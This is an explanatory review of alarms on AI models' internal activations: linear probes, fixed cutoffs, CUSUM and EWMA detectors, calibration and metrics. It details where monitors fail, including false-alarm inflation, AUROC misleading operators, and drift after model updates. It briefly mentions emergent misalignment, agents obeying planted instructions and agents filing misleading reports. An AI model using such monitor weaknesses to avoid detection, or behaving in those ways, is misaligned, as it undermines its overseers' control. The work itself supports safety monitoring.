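# Fixed-threshold and trajectory-based alarms for monitoring the internal states of AI models

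## What does an alarm on a model's internal states watch?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To pick the next token, the network runs the text so far through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token answer produces about 65 million numbers that the user never sees.

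An activation monitor reads the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. The model's operator wants to know early enough to act if a user has begun to plan a cyberattack or the model has started to invent facts. The simplest rule for raising an alarm compares each reading with a fixed cutoff. A trajectory alarm uses a sequence of readings.

### From an activation to a score

Most monitors start with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. Often it then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

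score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score grows as the activation moves along that direction. A higher score means a more suspicious state.

The weights come from labelled examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 8,000 exchanges, some of them "high-stakes", meaning that a wrong answer could do real harm. They then trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to tell the high-stakes exchanges from the rest. Each token has its own activation, so they also had to combine the tokens to get one verdict per exchange. Plain averaging did well, as did two methods that learn which tokens to weight more heavily. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes many probe designs using the same three steps: transform the activation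 at each position, score it, and combine the scores into one number.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be exactly what its makers intended. For example, McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a high-stakes rating to a remark about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit.

### Why not just read the text?

The obvious alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than comparable language-model monitors, because the main model has already computed the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe can also score every token as it appears, and so catch harm in the middle of an answer. The two kinds of monitor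 also seem to fail on different cases, which is a reason to run both. *Activation Monitoring*, which compared simple probes with text classifiers, found that their errors were uncorrelated.

The network computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so a monitor with unlimited skill that saw all of that text could, in principle, work out anything the activations contain, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A probe therefore makes the same information easier to get, unless the text monitor sees only part of the input, in which case the probe may also provide information the monitor lacks. Probes also have a practical drawback because internal states are specific to one model and, as Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, outsiders often have no access to them.

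The evidence on accuracy is mixed. With the alarm limit set so that 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm, McKenzie and colleagues' probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while a prompted Llama-70B caught about 55%. Alfano and colleagues found the opposite in long agent sessions, using a more elaborate probe and over a million labelled passages. Their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor built on the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. However, their probe was specialised for cyber misuse, and Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model. The text monitors did better on short, isolated requests at low false-alarm rates.

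### Five kinds of trajectory

A trajectory is an ordered sequence of internal states or of scores. The sequence can run along layers, tokens, turns, requests or model versions, and an alarm that follows one of these may miss what happens along another.

The shortest trajectory fits inside one forward pass. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) defines it as the series of states a single token goes through, from its embedding (the numbers that first represent the token) to the final layer, where the network predicts the next token. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) looks for factual errors by measuring how much the token's state changes between each pair of adjacent layers and combining these changes into a score.

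Alfano and colleagues plot a trajectory along tokens, showing their probe's score over 19 consecutive tokens of one harmful request. No single word shows that the request is harmful. The score starts near zero and climbs as the request unfolds, and the alarm goes off at the first token whose score is above the limit.

Conversations add a slower sequence, with one reading per turn. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a model's average activation when it acts as the usual helpful assistant and subtracted its average when it plays other characters. They then tracked where the model's replies fell along the resulting direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The model stayed within its usual range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from the assistant end in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions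 about AI. The drift looks gradual on average, but the user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn, so some of the apparent buildup may just be the conversation moving on to stranger subjects.

An operator can also monitor the sequence of requests across a whole service. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for language models that choose among listed options. For each input, it averages the final-layer activations over the tokens that describe the situation and measures how far the average lies from a pool of ordinary inputs. Separate detectors monitor the sequence of decisions for signs of a shift. Monitoring across accounts can also help catch misuse, because an attacker can split a harmful task among many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown,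 Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines weak signs of misuse from similar requests across accounts. It compares summaries of the text rather than the model's activations, so it supports monitoring traffic more than monitoring internal states.

The slowest trajectory is the change in a model's internal states over the course of training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored models for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Every ten training steps, they saved a checkpoint, ran 115 neutral prompts through it, and measured how far its average activation had moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to build the monitor, it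 missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm went off at or before the point when behavioural tests first showed the problem.

Released versions of a model form the same kind of sequence. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its alarm limit unchanged while they replaced the model with an updated one. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts that set off the alarm rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

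### Three choices behind every alarm

These monitors look quite different, but three choices describe each one: what it compares the reading with, how much of the past it keeps, and where it sets its limit.

| Monitor | Compares the reading with | Keeps from the past | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of Shire and Kim | A direction learned from harmful and benign prompts | Nothing | Flags 1% of benign prompts when first set |
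| Cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues | Patterns learned from harmful and harmless passages | A running state, renewed at every token | Flags at most 5% of benign validation sessions |
| Training monitor of Nghiem and colleagues | The same model before finetuning | The starting state | A predicted rate of misaligned answers above 6% |
| Stream detectors of *SHIFT-JEV* | Normal values of each signal | A running sum or a window of recent decisions | At most 5% of streams without a shift raise an alarm |

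The last column has an entry in every row. A trajectory alarm also ends in a threshold, and Xie gives a formula that makes this plain. Call the scores so far Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ. The alarm goes off at the first step t where

Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

with W standing for any statistic of the scores and b for the alarm limit. If W is just the latest score, the rule is a fixed cutoff. If W is the average of the last ten scores, the rule is already a trajectory alarm. A detector that measures distance from normal behaviour fits the formula as well, because someone still has to decide how far is too far.

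Fixed cutoffs and trajectory alarms differ in degree, and it can be hard to classify a monitor as one or the other. Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateless if it scores each token from the current activation alone, and stateful if it also uses earlier positions. Their own probe is stateful. It compares each score with an unchanging limit, as a fixed cutoff does, but the score also depends on earlier tokens. Even a stateless probe uses earlier tokens indirectly, because the language model mixes information from them into each new activation.

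Both families of alarm come from factory quality control. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart, which compares each new measurement with limits set around the normal range. In 1954, E. S. Page published the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time and so detects slight, lasting shifts. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) says Shewhart's chart handles such shifts poorly because the chart ignores past observations.

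### How to measure an alarm

Suppose a monitor keeps only the highest score from each conversation. Five benign conversations score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8. Four harmful ones score 3, 6, 9 and 10. The alarm goes off at 7 or above.

One of the five benign conversations sets off the alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20% per conversation. Two of the four harmful conversations also set it off, so recall (the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags) is 50%. Together, these two rates are the operating point, which changes with the limit. A limit of 5 raises recall to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 40%.

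AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one. The example has 20 such pairs, and the harmful conversation scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. The calculation doesn't use an alarm limit, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing probes but risky as a guide to how an alarm will behave. If a model update added 3 points to every score, the AUROC would still be 0.8, but three of the five benign conversations would then reach the limit of 7, a false-alarm rate of 60%.

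Real monitors show the same gap. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the updates that Shire and Kim tested, including the one with the fifteenfold rise in false alarms. Gao tested whether a probe could predict that an AI agent would obey malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. One version reached an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed when the limit was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

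A false-alarm rate also means little unless it is clear whether the rate is per check or per task. Gao calculates that a 5% chance of a false alarm per check becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one over ten independent checks of the same harmless task. The increase is larger for monitors that check every token.

Two further measures apply to alarms that run continuously, and both are counted in steps. The average run length is the mean number of steps before an alarm; under normal behaviour, that is the mean time between false alarms. Detection delay is the number of steps between a change and the alarm. If an answer turns harmful at token 40 and the alarm sounds at token 46, the delay is six tokens. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses an average run length of 100 tokens, which equals a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The answers in the study run to about 120 tokens,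 and if false alarms were independent across tokens, roughly 70% of clean answers of that length would raise at least one.

Increasing the run length between false alarms also increases the delay in detecting a real change. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts very slightly after step 500. With a CUSUM limit of 2, the alarm comes 60 steps after the shift. A limit of 1 would detect the shift sooner, but it gives a false alarm at step 112.

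An average delay can make a monitor look faster than it is if it leaves out the cases the monitor missed. Itkin's best detector, which uses features of the text and the model's word probabilities rather than activations, took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to react to invented content in the cases it caught, which were under a third of the total. With the missed cases included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

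AUROC over whole answers doesn't measure timing, because an answer's highest score counts the same whether it comes before the trouble or long after it. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied probes for answers that collapse into endless repetition. On one model, three probes scored equally on AUROC, but one flagged more than three times as much of the stretch just before the repetition began as either of the others. On two of the three models tested, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition. On the third, it came after the repetition had started.

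## How does a fixed cutoff work, and what can its calibration promise?

Building a fixed cutoff takes two sets of data: labelled examples to fit the probe, and separate benign examples to set the limit.

### From a probe to a limit

Engineers usually fit a linear probe by logistic regression. Some numbers in an activation are much larger than others, so they often standardise each one first, subtracting its average m in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation s:

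score = σ(w · (h − m)/s + b)

The fitting procedure then adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss over the training examples. A harmful example adds −log(score) to the loss and a benign one adds −log(1 − score), so confident wrong answers add the most. Because the probe has thousands of weights, it can fit chance patterns in a small training set, and a penalty on large weights reduces this.

The score looks like a probability, but a limit of 0.5 has no special meaning, because training sets often contain far more harmful examples than real traffic does, which pushes the scores up. Operators therefore set the limit using benign data that the probe was not trained on. Reusing the training examples would make the limit too low, because a probe gives unusually low scores to the benign examples it was fitted on. Suppose operators have 1,000 new benign conversations and want a false-alarm rate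 of 1% per conversation. They take the highest score in each conversation, sort the 1,000 results, and set the limit at the eleventh highest, which is the 0.99 quantile. Ten conversations, or 1%, score above it.

Alfano and colleagues used two limits, one for users' requests and one for the model's replies, because benign requests and benign replies have different typical scores. They then moved both limits by the same amount until at most 5% of benign validation sessions raised an alarm. The text monitors were harder to tune because they gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many sessions tied. With a target of 1%, the probe flagged 38 of 3,846 benign sessions. The text monitor Kimi K3 flagged 23, because the next lower limit would have exceeded that target.

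Shewhart's control chart sets its limits three standard deviations above and below the average. If the measurements follow a bell curve, each one has a 0.0027 chance of falling outside the limits, or about one false alarm in 370 measurements, as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* calculates. Probe scores may not follow a bell curve, but a cutoff set at a quantile of the scores works whatever the shape of their distribution.

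### What a single limit does well

A fixed cutoff reacts quickly to a large jump in scores but slowly to a small one. Suppose token scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, benign scores average 0, and the limit is 3. If harmful content raises the average to 4, each token has an 84% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes 1.2 tokens on average. If the average rises only to 1, each token has a 2.3% chance, and the average wait is about 44 tokens. Like Shewhart's chart, the rule makes no use of earlier scores that were raised but below the limit.

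It also takes very little compute. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B needs only 4,096 multiplications per token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

A fixed cutoff is easy to audit because the rule is just a list of weights and one limit. Anyone with the stored scores can recompute every alarm and count how many a different limit would have raised. The operator also doesn't need to model how scores change over time, or guess when harm will begin or how much it will shift the scores. The drawback is that the same limit applies to token 5 and token 5,000, even if benign scores tend to rise as a conversation gets longer.

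### How repeated looks multiply false alarms

The rise in false alarms that Gao calculated for ten checks follows a simple formula. If each check has a false-alarm probability p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, if false alarms are independent across tokens. To keep that chance at 1%, the operator would need a per-token rate of about one in 100,000. Agent sessions are much longer, with a median of about 19,000 tokens in Alfano and colleagues' data.

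In practice, scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If one token in a harmless passage about malware scores high, the next few probably will too. According to Gao, the chance of at least one false alarm over n tokens lies between the per-token rate p and np (or 1, if np exceeds 1), whatever the correlation. It is p if false alarms always occur on all the tokens together, and np if no two ever occur together. For a rate of 0.001 over 1,000 tokens, the range runs from 0.1% to 100%, so the per-token rate alone is almost useless for predicting how many conversations will raise an alarm.

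The statistics of rare events give a more useful estimate of the chance that a conversation has no crossings. Let τ be the expected number of crossings in the conversation. If scores are independent, the chance is close to e^(−τ). If crossings come in clusters, it becomes e^(−θτ). *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) explains that 1/θ is the average number of crossings in a cluster. The table applies both formulas to a per-token rate of 0.001.

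| Tokens in the conversation | Chance of a false alarm, independent scores | Chance of a false alarm, clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Clustering doesn't change the total number of crossings. It packs them into fewer conversations, which helps if the operator pays for each interrupted conversation.

A simpler approach is for the operator to take the highest score from each benign conversation and set the limit at a quantile of those maximums. The operator then doesn't need to estimate the correlation between tokens, because the maximums already reflect any correlation. Alfano and colleagues calibrate by session because one false flag can interrupt a whole session of harmless work.

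The unit also matters for reporting. With the limit set to flag 5% of benign sessions, their probe flagged 5.44% of benign test sessions but 10.83% of benign passages. The rate per passage is higher because it includes passages labelled benign in harmful sessions. The probe flagged 21.0% of those, but only 0.80% of passages in wholly benign sessions. When the researchers read the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many seemed to be harmful, so some of these false alarms are probably labelling errors.

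### Conformal risk control

A quantile describes the conversations in the calibration sample, but the operator needs to know how the limit will perform on new ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to choose a limit so that the expected loss on new data stays below a chosen level. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a monitor that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The paper's scores come mostly from separate verifier models rather than activations, but the method works with any score.

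The loss covers the whole sequence. For a benign sequence, it is 1 if any score exceeds the limit λ, and 0 otherwise. Let R(λ) be the share of n benign calibration sequences with a loss of 1, and let α be the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The method picks the lowest limit for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the next sequence sets off the alarm.

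*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a monitor for coordinated probing of websites by groups of AI agents, calibrates its limit on 299 benign streams of web traffic, with a target of 1%. The formula allows at most two of the streams to exceed the limit, since (2 + 1)/300 = 1%, so the limit is the third-highest maximum score. If the next benign stream is like the other 299, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 300. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top three, which has a probability of 3/300. With fewer than 99 benign streams, no finite limit can meet a 1% target.

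The proof also requires that a higher limit never increases the loss. The loss above satisfies this, but a count of separate warnings doesn't. With scores of 5, 3 and 5, a limit of 2 gives one long warning, while a limit of 4 gives two short ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail badly for losses like this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of them, provided the method is stable, which roughly means that leaving out one calibration example hardly changes the result.

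*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the guarantee as an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. An operator has only one calibration sample, which may be an unlucky one. With 299 independent calibration streams and the limit at the third-highest score, the true false-alarm rate has about a 42% chance of being above 1%.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter guarantee, in which the true false-alarm rate stays below α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. They replace the observed false-alarm share with an upper confidence bound, which raises the limit and usually requires more data. Gao gets the same kind of guarantee from ranks. If the limit is the r-th highest of m independent benign scores, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, assuming no ties. With 299 streams, a 1% target and 95%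 confidence, the stricter guarantee raises the limit from the third-highest score to the highest.

The smallest usable sample is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target false-alarm rate and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For 95% confidence, that means 29 independent benign cases for a 10% target, 59 for 5%, and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's experiments, on an agent that uses a web application, had only 23 independent benign task types for calibration. That was too few for any finite cutoff to meet even the 10% target, so the monitor had to stay off. Recording more steps from the same tasks wouldn't have helped, because those steps wouldn't have been independent cases.

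Both guarantees assume that the calibration sequences and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Gao's version also requires full independence. Tokens within a conversation aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it, so the calibration has to use whole sequences. These should have similar lengths, since a longer sequence gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. A model update can break the exchangeability assumption, as the fifteenfold rise in false alarms reported by Shire and Kim suggests.

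The calibration guarantee can also fail when nothing obvious has changed. Gao calibrated a monitor for AI agents on 100 benign cases, aiming for a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The calculation gave 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.92%. With the same model and cutoff, 14 of 75 new cases (18.7%) raised false alarms. If the new cases had resembled the old ones, the probability of a result this bad would have been below 0.2%. The new cases involved different user tasks, which may have been enough to cause the higher rate.

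Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the overall mix of traffic. Alfano and colleagues' 5.44% combines very different rates: 2.48% for benign sessions from their synthetic tests, 6.93% for sessions from deployment, and 19.30% for sessions from the security company Gray Swan (a small sample, with a standard error of almost nine percentage points). On a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 0.56%. An operator who wants at most 5% for every group of users has to calibrate separately for each group, which requires enough benign data from each.

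Limiting the false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. Schirmer and colleagues tested the same rule on maths answers from a small model, using either scores from a trained verifier or the model's own word probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the rule caught over 90% of the wrong answers with the verifier's scores and about half with the word probabilities. With a good score, it was competitive with sequential tests in their experiments. Given enough labelled harmful sequences, the method can limit the share of missed cases instead, but the false-alarm rate may then be high.

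### What AUROC leaves out: the OpenVLA study

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows how an accurate score can fail to give a usable alarm. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers ran it in a simulator on five tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of 100 episodes with normal images, and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

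They recorded one activation per step and trained a logistic probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, such as dropping an object or picking up the wrong one. In the failed episodes with the black rectangle, a probe on layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.972 for the last 15 steps before the failure. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the average activations of failed and successful episodes, reached 0.654. A third method, which measured how much the robot's actions varied when the image changed slightly, did no better than chance, at 0.496.

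The limit for warnings was the 95th percentile of scores from runs with normal images. A warning began after two crossings in a row, lasted three steps, and was followed by a pause of five steps. This rule is slightly more than a fixed cutoff because it also takes one earlier crossing into account. It still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with normal images.

The number is less surprising given the length of an episode. Warnings were active for 2.63% of steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps. By design, 5% of steps cross a limit set at the 95th percentile, or about 19 per episode. If the crossings were independent, two in a row would happen about once per episode. The actual figure was more than three times that, so the crossings must have clustered, and requiring two in a row helped less than it would have with independent crossings.

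Some of these warnings may have been correct. "Clean" here means that the image was normal, and the robot failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes when the researchers watched without intervening. But even one correct warning for each of those failures would account for only about 0.4 of the 3.32.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. The probe's training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar episodes. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, AUROC fell to 0.689. They also counted warnings on the same clean runs they had used to set the cutoff, so the count could well be higher on new runs. Nobody checked the automatic failure times by hand. The probe was also trained on a window of 20 steps but tested on one of 15.

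AUROC also comes from failed episodes with the black rectangle, whereas the warning count comes from clean ones. A probe can rank steps well within the failed episodes and still give high scores to ordinary steps elsewhere. Even within the failed episodes, the warnings would often have been wrong. Precision, the share of flagged steps that came just before a failure, averaged about 0.35 across recall levels. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous steps are.

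So the study doesn't prove that the probe is useless as an alarm. A higher limit would have given fewer warnings, but Mahato and Ren don't report how many failures it would still have caught.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports recall at several limits for probes that detect misleading reports by AI agents. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With the limit set for a 5% false-alarm rate per turn, it caught all 37 sessions that contained such claims. At 2% it caught 56.8% of them, and at 1% only 18.9%. Recall is measured per session but the false-alarm rate is per turn, and a session can last up to 60 turns. If false alarms were independent, the 5% limit would also flag about 95% of honest 60-turn sessions, and the 1% limit would flag about 45%.

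## How do sequential detectors accumulate evidence?

A sequential detector combines scores that a fixed cutoff would treat separately. It updates a running statistic with each new score and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit.

The examples below use standardised scores. The monitor subtracts the benign average from each raw score and divides by the benign standard deviation, so benign scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the first examples, the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, which isn't true of real token scores.

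### Run rules and moving averages

Users of Shewhart's chart added run rules, which raise an alarm when scores inside the limits form an unlikely pattern. One rule applies when nine scores in a row fall on the same side of the average. Another applies when four out of five consecutive scores are more than one standard deviation from the average on the same side.

Each extra rule adds false alarms. Nine independent scores in a row fall on the same side of the center line by chance about once in 511 steps. Adding that rule to limits at three standard deviations cuts the mean time between false alarms from 370 steps to about 215. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore recommends charts that average or add up past scores instead.

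An operator can also recalibrate the limit after adding a run rule. De Negri and colleagues did this for probes that predict repetition, requiring 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row. Longer runs allowed a lower limit, so more tokens before the repetition scored above it. However, the alarm can't sound until the run is complete, and longer runs didn't make it sound any earlier.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, uses every past score but gives recent ones more weight:

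zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is the latest score, z starts at 0, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. With λ = 1, the rule is a fixed cutoff. Some deployed monitors smooth their probe scores this way.

Averaging reduces noise, so the limit can be much lower than 3. With λ = 0.2, the average has a standard deviation of one third once it has settled. A limit of 2.938 of these standard deviations, or about 0.98, gives one false alarm in 465 steps. A smaller λ averages over more scores and detects smaller shifts, but it also makes the average respond less to a sudden jump. Even with λ = 0.2, a single score would have to reach 4.9 to raise the alarm if the average started at 0.

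### Wald's test and Page's sum

An EWMA weights scores by their age. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, measures how much evidence each score provides. If p₁ is the distribution of harmful scores and p₀ the distribution of benign ones, the evidence in a score x is the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))

The log-likelihood ratio of a score is positive if the score is more likely under harm than under normal behavior. If scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and harm raises their mean from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio of a score x is δx − δ²/2. With δ = 1, a score of 1.4 adds 0.9 to the evidence for harm, and a score of 0.2 subtracts 0.3.

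The test adds up these values until the sum reaches one of two limits. For a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, the upper limit is about log((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is about log(β/(1 − α)). With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits are 4.5 and −2.3. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Wald's test assumes that a sequence is either harmful or harmless throughout, but a conversation may start harmless and turn harmful later. Each benign score lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, so the test would usually reach its lower limit within a few tokens and stop. Removing the lower limit doesn't help much. After 100 benign tokens the sum would be around −50. Harmful scores averaging 1 would raise it by about 0.5 per token, so it would take about 100 more tokens to return to zero.

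Page's CUSUM solves this by resetting the sum whenever it would fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k), with S₀ = 0

The alarm goes off when Sₙ exceeds a limit h. A score counts as evidence of harm only if it exceeds the allowance k. The table applies the rule to nine scores, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Step | Score | Score minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
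| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.4 (alarm) |

No score reaches 3, so a fixed cutoff at 3 never raises an alarm. CUSUM raises one at step 9, and since its sum was last at zero at step 2, the change probably began at step 3. Wald's sum for the same scores is only 4.2, because it still includes the −1.2 from the first two steps. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 raises an alarm at step 8, when it reaches 1.00 and crosses its limit of 0.98, and so does the four-out-of-five rule.

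Now suppose every score is 0 except for one spike of 3.5. A cutoff at 3 catches the spike immediately. The CUSUM rises to 3, then falls by 0.5 per step, reaching zero six steps later. Starting from zero, a single score would have to exceed 5.5 to trigger the CUSUM alarm. Factories often run both charts together for this reason, although this produces more false alarms.

### What the allowance and the limit do

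The allowance determines which shifts CUSUM detects fastest. The best allowance for a shift of δ is δ/2, because dividing the log-likelihood ratio for that shift by δ gives x − δ/2. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that no chart with the same time between false alarms detects that shift faster than CUSUM with this allowance.

The next table gives average run lengths from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and from the software company SAS. The first row gives the mean time between false alarms, and the other rows give the mean number of steps to an alarm if the shift is present from the start.

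| Shift, in standard deviations | Fixed cutoff at 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 1, h = 2.5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 358 | 465 | 370 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.25 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.85 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 | 1.31 | 1.85 | 1.39 |

The CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the cutoff, and with fewer false alarms. The cutoff becomes faster once the shift is slightly larger than 2.5 standard deviations. At 2.5, JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)* gives 3.24 steps for the cutoff and 3.11 for the CUSUM.

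The shift size at which a fixed cutoff becomes faster than a CUSUM depends on how the CUSUM is tuned. With an allowance of 1, the CUSUM is faster even for a shift of three standard deviations, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. The cutoff is faster at four, but only by about a tenth of a step. So under these ideal conditions, a fixed cutoff has little speed advantage for a lasting shift of any size. It is the better choice for spikes that end before the CUSUM's sum can build up.

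These charts react to shifts in either direction. Monitoring only for high scores halves the false alarms, to one in 741 steps for the cutoff and one in 931 for the CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, and barely changes the delays. The rest of this section uses these one-sided figures.

The limit h controls the false-alarm rate. In SAS's tables, with an allowance of 0.5, raising h from 4 to 5 to 6 increases the mean time between false alarms from 335 to 931 to 2,553 steps. The delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift also grows, from 8.4 to 10.4 to 12.4 steps. Each extra unit of h makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds two steps to the delay.

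### Lorden's bound

That exchange rate follows from a result that Gary Lorden proved in 1971. For a long mean time γ between false alarms, the shortest possible delay is about

log γ / D(p₁‖p₀)

The divisor is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of harmful and benign scores. It is how much evidence a harmful score provides on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The numerator, log γ, is roughly how much evidence the detector must collect to keep false alarms that rare.

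For a bell curve that shifts by δ, the divergence is δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. With δ = 1, each harmful score provides half a nat of evidence, and doubling the time between false alarms lengthens the delay by only (log 2)/0.5, or about 1.4 steps.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes Lorden's measure of detection delay as the average delay in the worst case, over every possible time of change and every possible history of scores before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when the sum is at zero, which is the case shown in the table of run lengths. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure that still uses the worst time of change but averages over the histories.

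The bound is an approximation that becomes exact only as γ grows. For γ = 931 and δ = 1, the formula gives 13.7 steps, but the CUSUM in the table takes 10.4. In theory, a limit of 5 guarantees at least e⁵, or 148, steps between false alarms. The actual figure of 931 is about six times as high, partly because the sum usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it.

Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the bound as false alarms become rarer. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts a stronger result that George Moustakides proved in 1986. For any γ, no rule with the same mean time between false alarms as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay. Both results assume that the scores are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known.

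CUSUM is optimal for that goal, but other rules are better for other goals. Xie and colleagues report that a Shewhart chart, a fixed cutoff on the latest likelihood ratio, is the best rule for maximising the chance of an alarm at the very step when the change occurs. Albert Shiryaev's rule suits an operator who knows how often changes happen. It updates the probability that a change has already occurred and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. If a change starts at any given step with a fixed small probability, this rule has the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm.

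Itkin applied Lorden's bound on detection delay to invented content in language-model answers. The 33 features measured for each token together provided an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token. With γ = 100 tokens, the bound is (log 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Itkin's CUSUM took 11.5 tokens on average, even counting only the cases it caught.

### What breaks the theory on a language model

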